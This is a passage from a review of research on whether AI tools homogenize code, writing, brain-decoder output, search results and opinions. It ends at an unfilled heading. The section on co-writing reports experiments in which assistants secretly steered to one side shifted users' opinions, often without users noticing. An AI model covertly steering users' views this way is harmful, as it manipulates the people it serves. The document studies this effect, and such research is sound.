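Each representation separated the two kinds of pair perfectly, but the test was easy. Real contestants often use the same general method and differ in how they clean the data or combine several models. The test can't show whether the embedding captures those differences, and a pretrained model may miss distinctions that are rare in its training data.

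Burtch then measured the average distance between submissions to the same contest. This average can hide a narrowing, because programs that fall into two distant clusters can be as far apart on average as programs that all differ. A second measure, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the programs vary in:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of all variation that lies along direction k. If four directions each hold a quarter of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one holds 70% and the other three hold 10% each, it falls to about 2.6. The table gives the change in monthly trend after ChatGPT's release, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

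| Measure | Written code (TF-IDF) | Approach (Voyage) |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance | −0.0017 (−0.0029 to −0.0005) | −0.0007 (−0.0021 to 0.0006) |
| Effective rank | −0.160 (−0.239 to −0.081) | +0.044 (−0.019 to 0.106) |

The written code clearly became more alike. The approaches show no clear change, but their interval for average distance includes −0.0017, so that result alone doesn't rule out that they converged as fast as the code did. The effective rank makes this less likely, as does a second embedding model, from Cohere, whose interval runs from −0.0011 to 0.0018. The data support the claim that approaches converged less than code, but they don't rule out some convergence in approaches.

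A more direct test points to some convergence of methods. Burtch trained a classifier to recognize code comments written by language models. By mid-2026 it flagged about 17% of submissions, which is a minimum, since people can delete or rewrite comments. In contests where the flagged share was ten percentage points higher, the average TF-IDF distance was 0.017 lower and the Voyage distance 0.009 lower (P = 0.028). The link with approach was about half as strong as the link with written code, but it was statistically significant and remained after Burtch controlled for code similarity. The flagged share had no significant link with effective rank for approach.

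This comparison between contests can't prove that AI narrowed the methods, because some problems may have one obvious solution and also suit AI assistants well. The flat trend over time doesn't rule out narrowing by AI either, since new techniques appeared in those years and could have offset it.

Burtch also broke the code into parts. Contestants' code became more alike in its variable names, its imported libraries (ready-made collections of code), and its commands for loading, handling and plotting data. The commands that call a machine-learning algorithm and the numbers that contestants set did not converge. These results don't cleanly separate code from approach, because some libraries exist mainly to run one type of algorithm. The convergence was concentrated in submissions that were already conventional, while the most unusual ones stayed as unusual as before.

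More similar programs might fail together. Kaggle ranks contestants on a public set of test data during the contest and on a hidden set at the end, so a program that fits the public data too closely drops in the final ranking. Among 129 contests, those with more similar submissions had larger collective drops, and severe drops were about twice as common in the most uniform ones. Similarity of approach seemed to matter more than similarity of code, but Burtch couldn't separate the two reliably. Most of the variation came from differences between contests rather than changes over time, so AI may have had little to do with it.

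### Style and identity in 880,000 texts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues studied more than 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. To follow changes over time, they collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. They scored the complexity of each text's writing and calculated how widely the scores varied within each month. For example, scores of 2, 5 and 8 have the same average as scores of 4, 5 and 6, but a wider spread.

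The spread narrowed after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. Among news articles, it dropped suddenly and then declined slightly. Among Reddit stories, it declined only gradually. Among abstracts, it was already shrinking before the release and then shrank faster. In *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?* (Medzerian, 2026), Sourati says that people who wrote plainly and people who wrote elaborately moved closer together, and stresses that writing did not become simpler.

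The researchers next tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict the spread of styles. It did for Reddit and the abstracts but not for news, perhaps because newsrooms already impose a common style. This evidence is fragile. The Reddit test fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data, and the news test used even fewer months, so its null result is weak evidence about newsrooms. Another weakness is that the AI detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If people had begun to write more conventionally for some other reason, the detector might have flagged more of their texts while the spread of styles narrowed.

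A rewriting experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rephrase them or correct their grammar. The spread of complexity usually shrank, in one case by half. In one exception, the spread grew from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the abstracts' grammar, though that change could be due to chance.

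Their evidence that the meaning survived is that the similarity between each text and its rewrite was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But a rewrite can score high despite an important change, such as the grammar edit in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues that reversed a student's comparison. Similarity scores also can't show whether different people's ideas became more alike, because every rewrite could stay close to its original while all of them shifted slightly in the same direction. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, the models' revisions did shift together, into a region where none of the human essays had been.

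Finally, Sourati and colleagues tested whether a text still reveals as much about its author after AI rewrites it. They trained classifiers on texts by people whose age, personality, politics or moral values they knew, then applied them to AI rewrites of the same texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average. Accuracy at predicting the party affiliation of members of Congress from their words fell from 0.664 to 0.591, where guessing would give 0.490. The classifiers also wrongly labeled the rewrites as the work of people who were older, male, more liberal, more morally concerned and less empathic.

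Some of this loss may come from the test, because the classifiers were trained on unedited texts. They might have done better if trained on rewrites, which could contain the same clues in another form. Some individual clues also weakened less than the researchers suggest. They report a weaker link between extraversion and pronouns, but the correlation only fell from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance. Other links shrank considerably. Women used more words for negative emotions than men, but the difference fell from 0.25 standard deviations in the originals to 0.09 in the rewrites.

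### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers measured different kinds of wording and different kinds of ideas.

| Study | Measure of wording | Measure of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues | Variety within each essay: rose | Distance between applicants' essays: fell |
| Burtch | Distance between contestants' code: fell | Distance between contestants' approaches: no clear change |
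| Sourati and colleagues | Spread of complexity across writers: fell | Similarity of each text to its own rewrite: high |

The wording results don't conflict, because a model could give every applicant the same richer vocabulary. Comparing the essays' words with TF-IDF would show whether that happened. On ideas, only the essay and program results conflict, since Sourati and colleagues didn't measure how much people's ideas differed from one another.

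Part of that remaining conflict could also come from measurement, because changing an essay's style can change its embedding. To find out how much, researchers could build a test like Burtch's made-up programs, writing five life stories in five styles each and checking whether their measure groups the essays by story or by style. If it grouped them partly by style, some of the apparent convergence of applicants' ideas would be convergence of wording.

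Burtch thinks that incentives matter too, because Kaggle rewards contestants for beating one another. But applicants also compete for limited places. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) raises the concern that converging essays would lose their value for telling applicants apart. Feedback may explain the difference. A contestant who tries the same method as everyone else soon sees a middling score and can try another. An applicant usually gets one decision, without reasons, and never sees the other essays, so an essay about resilience may feel original to its writer. Contestants have no reason to resist convergence in variable names, because unusual names don't help them win.

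Changes in who writes can also look like changes in how people write. If people who wrote very elaborate stories left Reddit, the range of styles there would narrow even if nobody wrote differently. To address this, Burtch followed contestants who had been active before ChatGPT. Their code moved closer to that of other contestants by 0.032, while the distance between approaches hardly changed (−0.002), so an influx of newcomers probably doesn't explain the result. But contestants choose what to publish, and those with unusual methods have a reason to keep them private until the contest ends. The share who published stayed about the same, though the kinds of methods they published may have changed.

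### Delegation in a program and in an essay

Burtch's explanation is that people specify some choices when they ask a model for help and leave others to the model. The choices they specify stay varied, and the others converge on the model's defaults.

Suppose contestants must write a program that predicts how many bicycles people will hire each hour. One asks an assistant for a program that uses decision trees and treats holidays separately. Another asks for a neural network that uses the previous week's weather. Neither specifies the random seed, the variable names or how to draw the chart, and the assistant sets the seed to 42, gives the main table the same name and draws the same kind of chart in both programs. The programs look alike but predict hires differently, because each contestant chose the method.

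Personal essays are different because an applicant can leave part of the idea to the model. Suppose one applicant asks for 500 words about caring for a grandmother after her stroke, and another asks for 500 words about a summer job in a restaurant kitchen. Each has specified an event but not what it meant, and the model may write that both learned patience and resilience. In a personal statement, that lesson is much of the idea. The essays still describe different events, but what they say about those events becomes more alike, even though their vocabulary may be richer than either applicant's own. If the first applicant had added that she came to resent her grandmother and was ashamed of it, the model would have had less room to supply the usual lesson.

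The same explanation fits the rewriting experiment. Someone who asks a model to rephrase a finished text has already chosen the content and leaves the style to the model, and style narrowed most clearly.

If this is right, the convergence should spread from details to methods as people hand over more of the task. Burtch expects this when people care only about the outcome, such as when a developer wants a bug fixed and doesn't mind how, or when they trust the model's judgment more than their own. The change could be hard to see at first. Suppose that 40% of contestants choosing for themselves would use decision trees, 30% a neural network and 30% a simpler formula, while an assistant given the choice would use decision trees 80% of the time and each of the others 10%.

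| Contestants who let the assistant choose the method | Chance that two programs use the same method |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| 20% | 37% |
| 50% | 44% |
| All | 66% |

The first fifth of contestants to delegate add less than three points, while the last half add 22. So a flat trend up to mid-2026 would be poor evidence that methods will stay varied once coding agents do most of the work from a one-line request.

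The account also has a weakness, which is that Burtch did not see contestants' prompts and inferred what they had delegated from what became more alike. That reasoning could explain almost any result, since anything that became more alike would count as delegated to the model. A proper test would first record what people specify, then check whether those parts stay varied. In a randomized trial that Burtch cites, ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas, which gives the account some support.

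Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, come closer to such a test by varying the instructions. They gave a model 1,375 student essays, on car-free cities or the American system for electing presidents, with three different requests. One asked only for an improved essay, another for stronger arguments, counterarguments and better links between paragraphs, and the third for a rewrite in the model's own way. The essays became far more alike in how they held together, with the variance falling by 70% to 78%, but more varied in their range of perspectives. The model's changes also made depth of argument less varied, unless the instructions were more specific, in which case it became more varied.

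The request, as well as the model, therefore affects which features of the essays become more alike. But the researchers wrote the requests and used the same ones for every essay, so the students didn't choose what to keep or change. A language model from the same company as the one that rewrote the essays scored their structure, and its scores may not reflect the differences a teacher would notice.

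People can specify only the choices they know about. Dividing the data carelessly can make a program look better than it is, but a contestant who has never learned this won't mention the division in a prompt. The assistant will then divide the data by default, perhaps in the same way for thousands of others. So beginners are likely to delegate more than experts, even if both mean to keep control, and they are also unlikely to check the choices they delegate unknowingly.

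## Brain decoders and search tools built on shared embeddings

Brain decoding is the most literal case of thought going through a pretrained model. Everything the decoder puts on the screen has passed through the model, whereas someone who writes with a chatbot can always type a sentence without it. Researchers can often compare the decoder's output with what the person saw or heard.

Most systems that reconstruct pictures work in three steps. First, a scanner records brain activity while someone looks at an image, usually with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Next, a decoder trained on earlier pairs of recordings and images turns the voxel readings into an embedding. Finally, a generator, often a model built to make pictures from written prompts, turns the embedding into an image. The decoder learns from at most tens of thousands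 of recordings, while the generator has learned from a vast collection of other people's pictures.

### Realistic pictures of the wrong things

In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024), Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues re-tested two systems known for realistic results, Takagi and Nishimoto's StableDiffusionReconstruction and Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser. Both decode brain activity into embeddings from CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and captions in one space. Their developers had tested them on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 recordings per person. Shirakawa and colleagues also tested them on Deeprecon, a smaller dataset designed so that its training and test images share no categories. They compared both systems with iCNN, an older method that adjusts a picture until its features match the decoded ones.

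All three methods did reasonably well on the Natural Scenes Dataset. On Deeprecon, the two newer systems produced realistic pictures of the wrong things, even when the person had looked at a simple geometric shape. The iCNN pictures were faithful to what the person had seen in both datasets. Kamitani, the senior researcher, had helped create both iCNN and Deeprecon, so the same comparison from another laboratory would carry more weight.

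The Natural Scenes Dataset is less varied than its size suggests. Its images form about 40 clusters, each of which can be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis", and the test images fall into the same clusters as the training images. Shirakawa and colleagues therefore removed one cluster at a time from the training data, such as all the skiing pictures, and decoded brain recordings of people looking at pictures from that cluster. The decoded embeddings landed in the clusters that were still in the training data. For many of the removed clusters, the decoder never chose the right one, although random guessing among 40 would be right 2.5% of the time.

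A common test in this field can miss such a failure. In pairwise identification, researchers check whether the decoded embedding is closer to the right image than to another test image. Suppose the test images fall into k equal categories, and a decoder always recognizes the category but can only guess within it. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (1/k) × 0.5 + (1 − 1/k)

which is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten. A score of 95% can therefore come from a decoder that cannot tell one giraffe picture from another.

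Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled each voxel's readings across the test images, which destroyed any information about which image the person had seen. They then generated five pictures per test image and kept the one that most resembled the original, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done when presenting their results. Some of the chosen pictures were convincing matches. They give examples rather than a success rate, but the examples show that a good match chosen this way is poor evidence of decoding.

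### Why a linear decoder stays on its training plane

Both of the newer systems use a linear decoder. For each number in the embedding, it multiplies every voxel's reading by a learned weight and adds up the results. Let each row of X be a training recording and each row of Y the embedding of the image that the person saw. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights by an amount λ, learns the weights

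W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

For a new recording x, the decoder predicts Wᵀx, which rearranges to

prediction = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ, where m = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

Here y₁ to yₙ are the embeddings of the n training images. The new brain activity affects only m, which holds one number per training image, so the prediction is always a mixture of training embeddings. Shirakawa and colleagues call the resulting loss of range "output dimension collapse".

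Suppose an embedding has three numbers and the training set has three photographs:

- a giraffe: (1, 0, 1)
- an airplane: (0, 1, 1)
- a giraffe beside an airplane: (1, 1, 2)

In each of them, the third number is the sum of the first two, and the same is true of every mixture. For example, twice the giraffe minus the airplane is (2, −1, 1). All possible predictions therefore lie on one plane in the three-dimensional embedding space.

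Now suppose someone looks at a plain cross, whose embedding is (1, 1, 0). The closest point on the plane is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), and even a perfect scanner couldn't bring the prediction closer. That point has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the cross and exactly 1 with the giraffe beside the airplane, so a good generator would turn it into a sharp photograph of a giraffe beside an airplane.

The plane depends only on the training images. If a hundred people each had a decoder trained on these three photographs, all the decoders' predictions would lie on this plane, whatever the people looked at. So when people see different things that the training images don't cover, the decoded pictures can be more alike than the things they saw.

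More varied training images remove the limit. With a fourth photograph at (0, 0, 1), mixtures could reach every point in the space. In Shirakawa and colleagues' simulations, the number of training clusters a decoder needed to recognize a new one grew only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A dataset can therefore leave out some kinds of image, as long as the images it includes vary in every direction that matters.

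### When sparsity helps

Having too few training images causes the same problem, even if the images are varied. Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, note that Deeprecon has 1,200 training images, while each image is described by about a million features. Predictions can therefore vary in at most 1,200 directions. As in the example of the cross, they calculated the closest point to each test image that predictions could reach. The distance between that point and the image's true features, which no linear decoder of this kind could remove, made up 70% of the actual error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes.

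A sparse decoder can avoid this limit because it chooses a separate set of voxels for each number in the embedding, so each number gets its own mixture of training values. In the example, the voxels for the first two numbers might give the giraffe and the airplane a weight of 1 each, making both numbers 1. The voxels for the third number might give every photograph a weight of zero. The decoder then predicts (1, 1, 0), which is the cross.

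Leaving the plane helps only if the decoder finds the right voxels, and choosing them at random gives no benefit. According to Otsuka and colleagues' analysis, a decoder can find them from few training images when each feature depends on a small number of voxels and noise is low. If s of d voxels matter, an ideal method needs roughly s × ln(d/s) images, or about 265 for 50 voxels out of 10,000.

The sparse decoder helped much less on real recordings. On Deeprecon, it reduced the error only modestly for features from an image-recognition network, and it did no better than the ordinary decoder for CLIP embeddings. Otsuka and colleagues estimate that the noise in such recordings is about five times as large as the signal, so better measurements would probably help more than a better decoder. The method may also suit CLIP embeddings poorly if each of their numbers depends on activity spread over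 many voxels.

### How a fluent generator hides missing information

Viewers can tell that something is missing from a blurred picture, but a sharp one is weak evidence that decoding worked. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains why by comparing the chance of a realistic picture when the system has captured what the person saw with the chance when it hasn't. With a good generator, these might be 0.95 and 0.90, a ratio of 1.06, so seeing a realistic picture should hardly change anyone's mind. If the test is whether someone can use the picture to pick the right image out of 100, the chances might be 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90. These numbers are illustrative, and the argument doesn't depend on them. Processing after the recording can't add information about what the person saw, so any extra detail comes from the generator.

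The problem is worse for imagined images, which leave a weaker signal in the brain. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review of that work, recommends re-running each system with brain activity from a different trial and measuring how far its score falls. If the score stays the same when the other trial involved an image of the same category, the system has read only the category. Zhang, Liang and Zhou looked for controls of this general kind in ten studies. One study reported them fully and five reported them in part.

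The review also compiles results that partly answer the question for some systems. Raters chose between two pictures, one generated from the right recording and one from another. The same system made both, so its realism could not favour either, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| System | Image seen | Image imagined |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84% | 78% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80% | 74% |
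| MindEye2 | 83% | 57% |
| StableDiffusionReconstruction | 50% | 53% |

Of the two systems that Shirakawa and colleagues criticized, StableDiffusionReconstruction did no better than guessing here, while Brain-Diffuser clearly used the brain activity. Raters could often have chosen by category alone, which fits the earlier finding that Brain-Diffuser mostly recognizes familiar categories. But Brain-Diffuser also reached 72% on simple shapes that people saw, so it probably recovers some information even about unfamiliar images. MindEye2 fell from 83% on seen images to 57% on imagined ones. A good score on seen images can therefore reveal little about performance on imagined ones, though the imagined set also included concepts that had no corresponding image.

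### Language models in speech implants

Fluent sentences can hide missing information in the same way, which has practical consequences for people who can't speak. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for more than 3,800 hours. As he tries to speak, 256 electrodes record activity in the part of his brain that controls speech. A neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and language models turn the sounds into likely words and sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the best version of the system got 99.2% of the words right.

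Results vary greatly between people. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists a locked-in user whose error rate was 22% with a 50-word vocabulary and 48% in the best session with an unrestricted vocabulary. The result depends more on the language model when the brain signal is less clear.

A common way to combine the two sources, which Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, use in their experiments, is to add their scores:

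combined score = neural score + α × context score

The context score is higher for words that are more likely in that position, and α sets how much it counts. Suppose a man tries to say "Call Marit". The neural scores are 2 for "Marit" and 1 for "Mary", but the language model's context scores are −9 for "Marit" and −4 for "Mary", the more common name. With α at 0.1, "Marit" has the higher total, 1.1 to 0.6, but with α at 0.5, "Mary" does, −1 to −2.5. If developers choose the α that gives the fewest errors overall, common words will affect that choice most, because people say them most often.

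The language model usually makes decoding more accurate. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), Willett and colleagues studied another implant user, whose system got 19.7% of speech sounds wrong. When they decoded the same recordings with a better language model, the share of wrong words fell from 23.8% to 17.4%.

There is less evidence about rare words. An earlier study of the man with the home implant, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), found that the system decoded a word more accurately the more often it had appeared in the training sentences. He had to spell out some proper nouns because they weren't in the vocabulary. The link with training sentences could reflect how much training data the neural decoder had for each word, so it doesn't show how often the language model replaced a rare word with a common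 one. A better test would be to decode the same recordings with a smaller α and compare the errors on rare and common words.

Developers can also adapt the language model to what they expect users to say. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026), decoding from sensors outside the head worked better with a prompt describing communication by patients than with more general prompts. The same prompt might make it harder for a patient to convey a joke.

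### What users can veto

van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024), in *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, separate executory control, which is control over whether and when to say something, from guidance control, which is control over how to say it. In 2024 they thought that designs for guidance control were still largely conceptual. The home implant now offers both. After each sentence, the user can correct words, spell them letter by letter, rate the result, and decide whether the computer should read it aloud or type it.

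He used these options selectively. Of 183,060 sentences, the system got 53.3% exactly right, he corrected 12.9%, and he rated 26.1% as mostly correct. One that he rated mostly correct was "he was also creating a video game for killer whales". The sentence is fluent, so a reader can't tell which words are wrong.

Zhang and Liu found that context can make a brain decoder's errors look more certain. Their program matched brain recordings from people listening to speech with the segments they had heard. Adding evidence from earlier in the same sentence raised accuracy on the English recordings from 44% to 59%. They measured confidence by the top candidate's lead over the runner-up. Among answers that were wrong before context was added, a bigger lead usually meant the error had been corrected if the right answer had started in second or third place. If the right answer had started between 21st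 and 50th place, a bigger lead meant a correction was less likely. Cases where the right answer had started below 20th place accounted for 46.6% of the remaining errors, so a system that asked users to check only its lowest-confidence sentences would miss some of the worst errors.

A program that used the neural and context scores separately could give a short list of candidates in 74.5% of cases, compared with 56.7% for one that used only the combined lead. With either program, the right answer was on the list 92% of the time. An implant could similarly flag words that the language model ranked highly but the neural evidence didn't support, though these experiments used listeners rather than people trying to speak.

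Philosophers and engineers disagree about how much control the language model takes away. Maslen and Rainey argue in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* that it shapes what users "say" in ways they can't control. *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023) agrees in principle but replies that, as long as neural decoding is inaccurate, a language model brings the output closer to what the user intended. It treats completing a sentence before the user has tried to say it as a separate matter, where users may have to trade control for speed. The reply is convincing for most sentences, because the language model reduces errors so much. But for the man trying to call Marit, the same model moves the output further from what he intended.

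### Help with unexpected words

Combining a language model with brain activity doesn't have to make all the output more predictable. For *BrainLLM*, Ye, Ai and colleagues (2023) used functional MRI recordings of people reading or listening to text. They trained a small network to turn the recordings into embeddings that the language model Llama 2 could take as input alongside the preceding words. The control version was the same, except that it received brain recordings from the wrong moments.

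One person heard "I'm just standing there like" followed by "the proverbial deer in headlights". The control version continued the first phrase with "an idiot", and BrainLLM continued it with "a deer in the headlights". Across three datasets, BrainLLM gave the actual continuation a higher probability than the control version did in 65% to 79% of cases. Brain activity helped more with text to which Llama 2 on its own gave a low probability.

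The relationship was weak, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.15, and BrainLLM still did worse on surprising text than on predictable text. Even on the dataset where it had the largest advantage, it made about 89 errors per 100 words, compared with 91 for the control version. The result shows that brain recordings can counteract a language model's bias toward predictable text, but only slightly at this accuracy.

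None of these experiments shows that anyone's thinking became narrower. Someone looking at a cross still sees a cross when the computer draws a giraffe, and the implant user knows what he meant to say about the video game. But the report of the thought does become narrower, which matters to anyone who relies on it. Long use could still change speakers if they learned that unusual words fail and stopped trying them. The man with the home implant produced longer sentences as the study went on, which is weak evidence against this, but a count of his rare words over time would be more informative.

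### Semantic search

Search tools use embeddings more simply. A semantic search engine computes an embedding for the query and ranks documents by how close their embeddings are to it. It returns existing documents instead of mixtures, so output dimension collapse doesn't apply in the same form. But the engine can't separate queries that its embedding model represents alike. In the earlier two-number example, the sentence saying that a street closure would hurt shops and the one saying it would help them had a similarity of 0.80. Residents who searched with these opposing sentences might get largely the same pages.

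Semantic search could also widen what people find. Someone who searched for "lose customers" would find the page about hurting shops, which a word-matching search would miss because the page shares no words with the query. Wright and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with web search doesn't show which effect is larger, because it didn't compare different ways of ranking pages. An experiment could do so by giving people the same subject, letting them write their own queries, and randomly assigning each person to a semantic or a word-matching engine. If the pages people opened overlapped more in the semantic group, semantic search would have narrowed what they found.

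## What remains in writers' minds when the assistant is gone

Someone whose essay contains a stock paragraph from an assistant may still think as they always did. To learn whether people's thinking has changed, researchers have to take the tool away and test them again. They have done this for opinions, creative ideas and vocabulary. Some effect usually remains a few minutes later, but there is little evidence about what remains after a month. Hardly anyone has tested whether people come to use the same categories.

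### Opinions after writing with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, which suggested text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad. Later in the same session, everyone answered a survey without the assistant.

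People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts, but their survey answers moved less. Of the people who wrote alone, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had praised it, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations. An assistant that criticized social media moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations the other way. The difference in the posts was about 0.5 standard deviations.

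Only 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided when the suggestions matched their view, and 30% when they didn't. The researchers also asked people afterwards what they had thought before writing, and these recollections differed between the groups by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may therefore have felt that they had held their new opinion all along.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments in which Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other issues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing. Some had autocomplete that favoured testing, some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and some had neither. Autocomplete moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

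Opinions also moved among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted no suggestions. These users were self-selected, but they were probably harder to persuade than average, since people who disagreed with the assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment accepted less of its text.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not change. Warning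 some participants about the bias before they wrote and telling others immediately afterwards did not reduce the shift.

How long these shifts last is unknown. A Chinese newspaper article, *AI与人* (Liu, 2026), reports that the influence still showed in surveys weeks later. This may be a misunderstanding, because the weeks in the second experiment passed between the first survey and the writing, and Dolan says the researchers measured only short-term effects.

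Researchers have followed people for longer after conversations in which an AI openly argued for a position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the effect fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. If shifts from co-writing faded at the same rates, a half-point shift would shrink to about 0.2 points after a month and 0.07 points after five to ten months. Someone who writes with the same assistant every day might renew the shift before it faded, but no one has tested this.

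### A shift can leave opinions as varied as before

Naaman told Science News that AI can homogenize "our thoughts" as well as our words. But a group's average opinion can move without its members becoming more alike. Suppose five residents rate a plan to close the main street on a scale from 0 to 10. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures the spread of their scores.

| What happens | Scores | Mean | Variance |
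|---|---|---|---|
| Before using an assistant | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 7 | 4.5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 7.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1 |

If everyone moves up by 1, the residents disagree as much as before, but if everyone moves halfway to 7, the mean rises by the same amount and most of the variance disappears. Readers can't tell these two cases apart from a study that reports only means, and the last case wouldn't show up in it at all.

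Both co-writing studies mainly report differences in means, but the percentages published for Jakesch and colleagues' survey allow a rough check on the spread of opinions. If "yes" is scored as 1, undecided as 0 and "no" as −1, the answers of people who wrote alone have a variance of 0.68. The effect size implies that about 25% of people with the favourable assistant answered "no", which gives that group's answers a variance of about 0.66. Their opinions therefore shifted but stayed almost as varied. However, a question with only three answers is a crude measure and can't show whether opinions narrowed among people who all said "yes".

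Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment could give a better answer because it has each person's earlier opinion. Researchers could fit the line

opinion after = a + b × opinion before

In the table, moving everyone up by 1 gives b = 1, and moving everyone halfway to 7 gives b = 0.5. Real answers contain noise, which pushes b below 1 even when nothing has changed, so the useful comparison is between people who had the assistant and people who wrote alone. A lower b with the assistant would suggest that it drew different people towards the same view. The variance of the later answers would show whether they had become more alike overall.

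A shift in opinion can matter even if opinions stay just as varied. Naaman points out that to change the result of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The effect on variety depends on whether everyone uses the same assistant. If half of a population used Jakesch and colleagues' favourable assistant and half used the critical one, opinions would become slightly more varied.

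### Creative tasks without the assistant

Experiments on creativity come closer to measuring spread, because they compare people's ideas with one another. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) asked 460 people for creative uses of objects such as a tyre or a shoe. In three two-minute rounds, one group had no help, another saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas. After playing Snake for a minute, everyone worked on a new object without help.

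In this unaided test, people who had seen ideas gave responses about as varied as those from people who had had no help. Kumar and colleagues report that people who had seen strategies produced more similar ideas, and conclude that homogenization can persist after the tool is gone. A shared strategy could plausibly have this effect, since many people who learned to start by combining the object with something else might do the same with the next object.

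The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers' significance test for the final round (p = 0.017) compares the ideas within each person's own list, so it doesn't measure collective diversity. They compared people with one another by repeatedly drawing seven ideas from each group's pool, but they give no final-round significance test for that comparison. The groups also hadn't differed on this measure while they had help, so any effect would have to have appeared only after the strategies were gone.

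Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, studied fewer people for much longer. They had 61 college students do two creative tasks a day for a week, listing uses for an object and improving a product. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7. On days 2 to 6, 31 students had ChatGPT and 30 did not. In a follow-up survey about a month later, the students listed uses for a sponge. The table gives the average embedding similarity between students' answers on the uses task.

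| Day | ChatGPT group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 2 to 6, average | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 7, without ChatGPT | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 30, without ChatGPT | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The difference between the groups was 0.13 on average while one of them had ChatGPT, 0.03 the day after (day 7) and 0.06 a month later (day 30). Liu and colleagues conclude that homogeneity persists. Their other measures only partly support this conclusion. In both unaided tests, the answers of students who had used ChatGPT shared more strings of characters than the other group's did. But when the researchers plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map, the two groups covered equally large areas on day 7, and the ChatGPT group covered a smaller area only on day 30.

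It is odd for an effect of using ChatGPT to double after three weeks without it. The different object may explain the change, or some students may have kept using ChatGPT at home. Longer answers could also explain it, because longer texts tend to score as more similar. The ChatGPT group's lists on day 30 were probably longer, since they covered 5.4 kinds of use on average, compared with 4.3 in the control group.

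The result will also seem more certain than it is if the significance test treated pairs of texts as independent, as the test in Agarwal and colleagues' essay study did. The month-long follow-up makes this experiment valuable, but researchers would need to repeat it with several hundred people and answers of equal length before anyone could rely on its result.

### Words that people go on using

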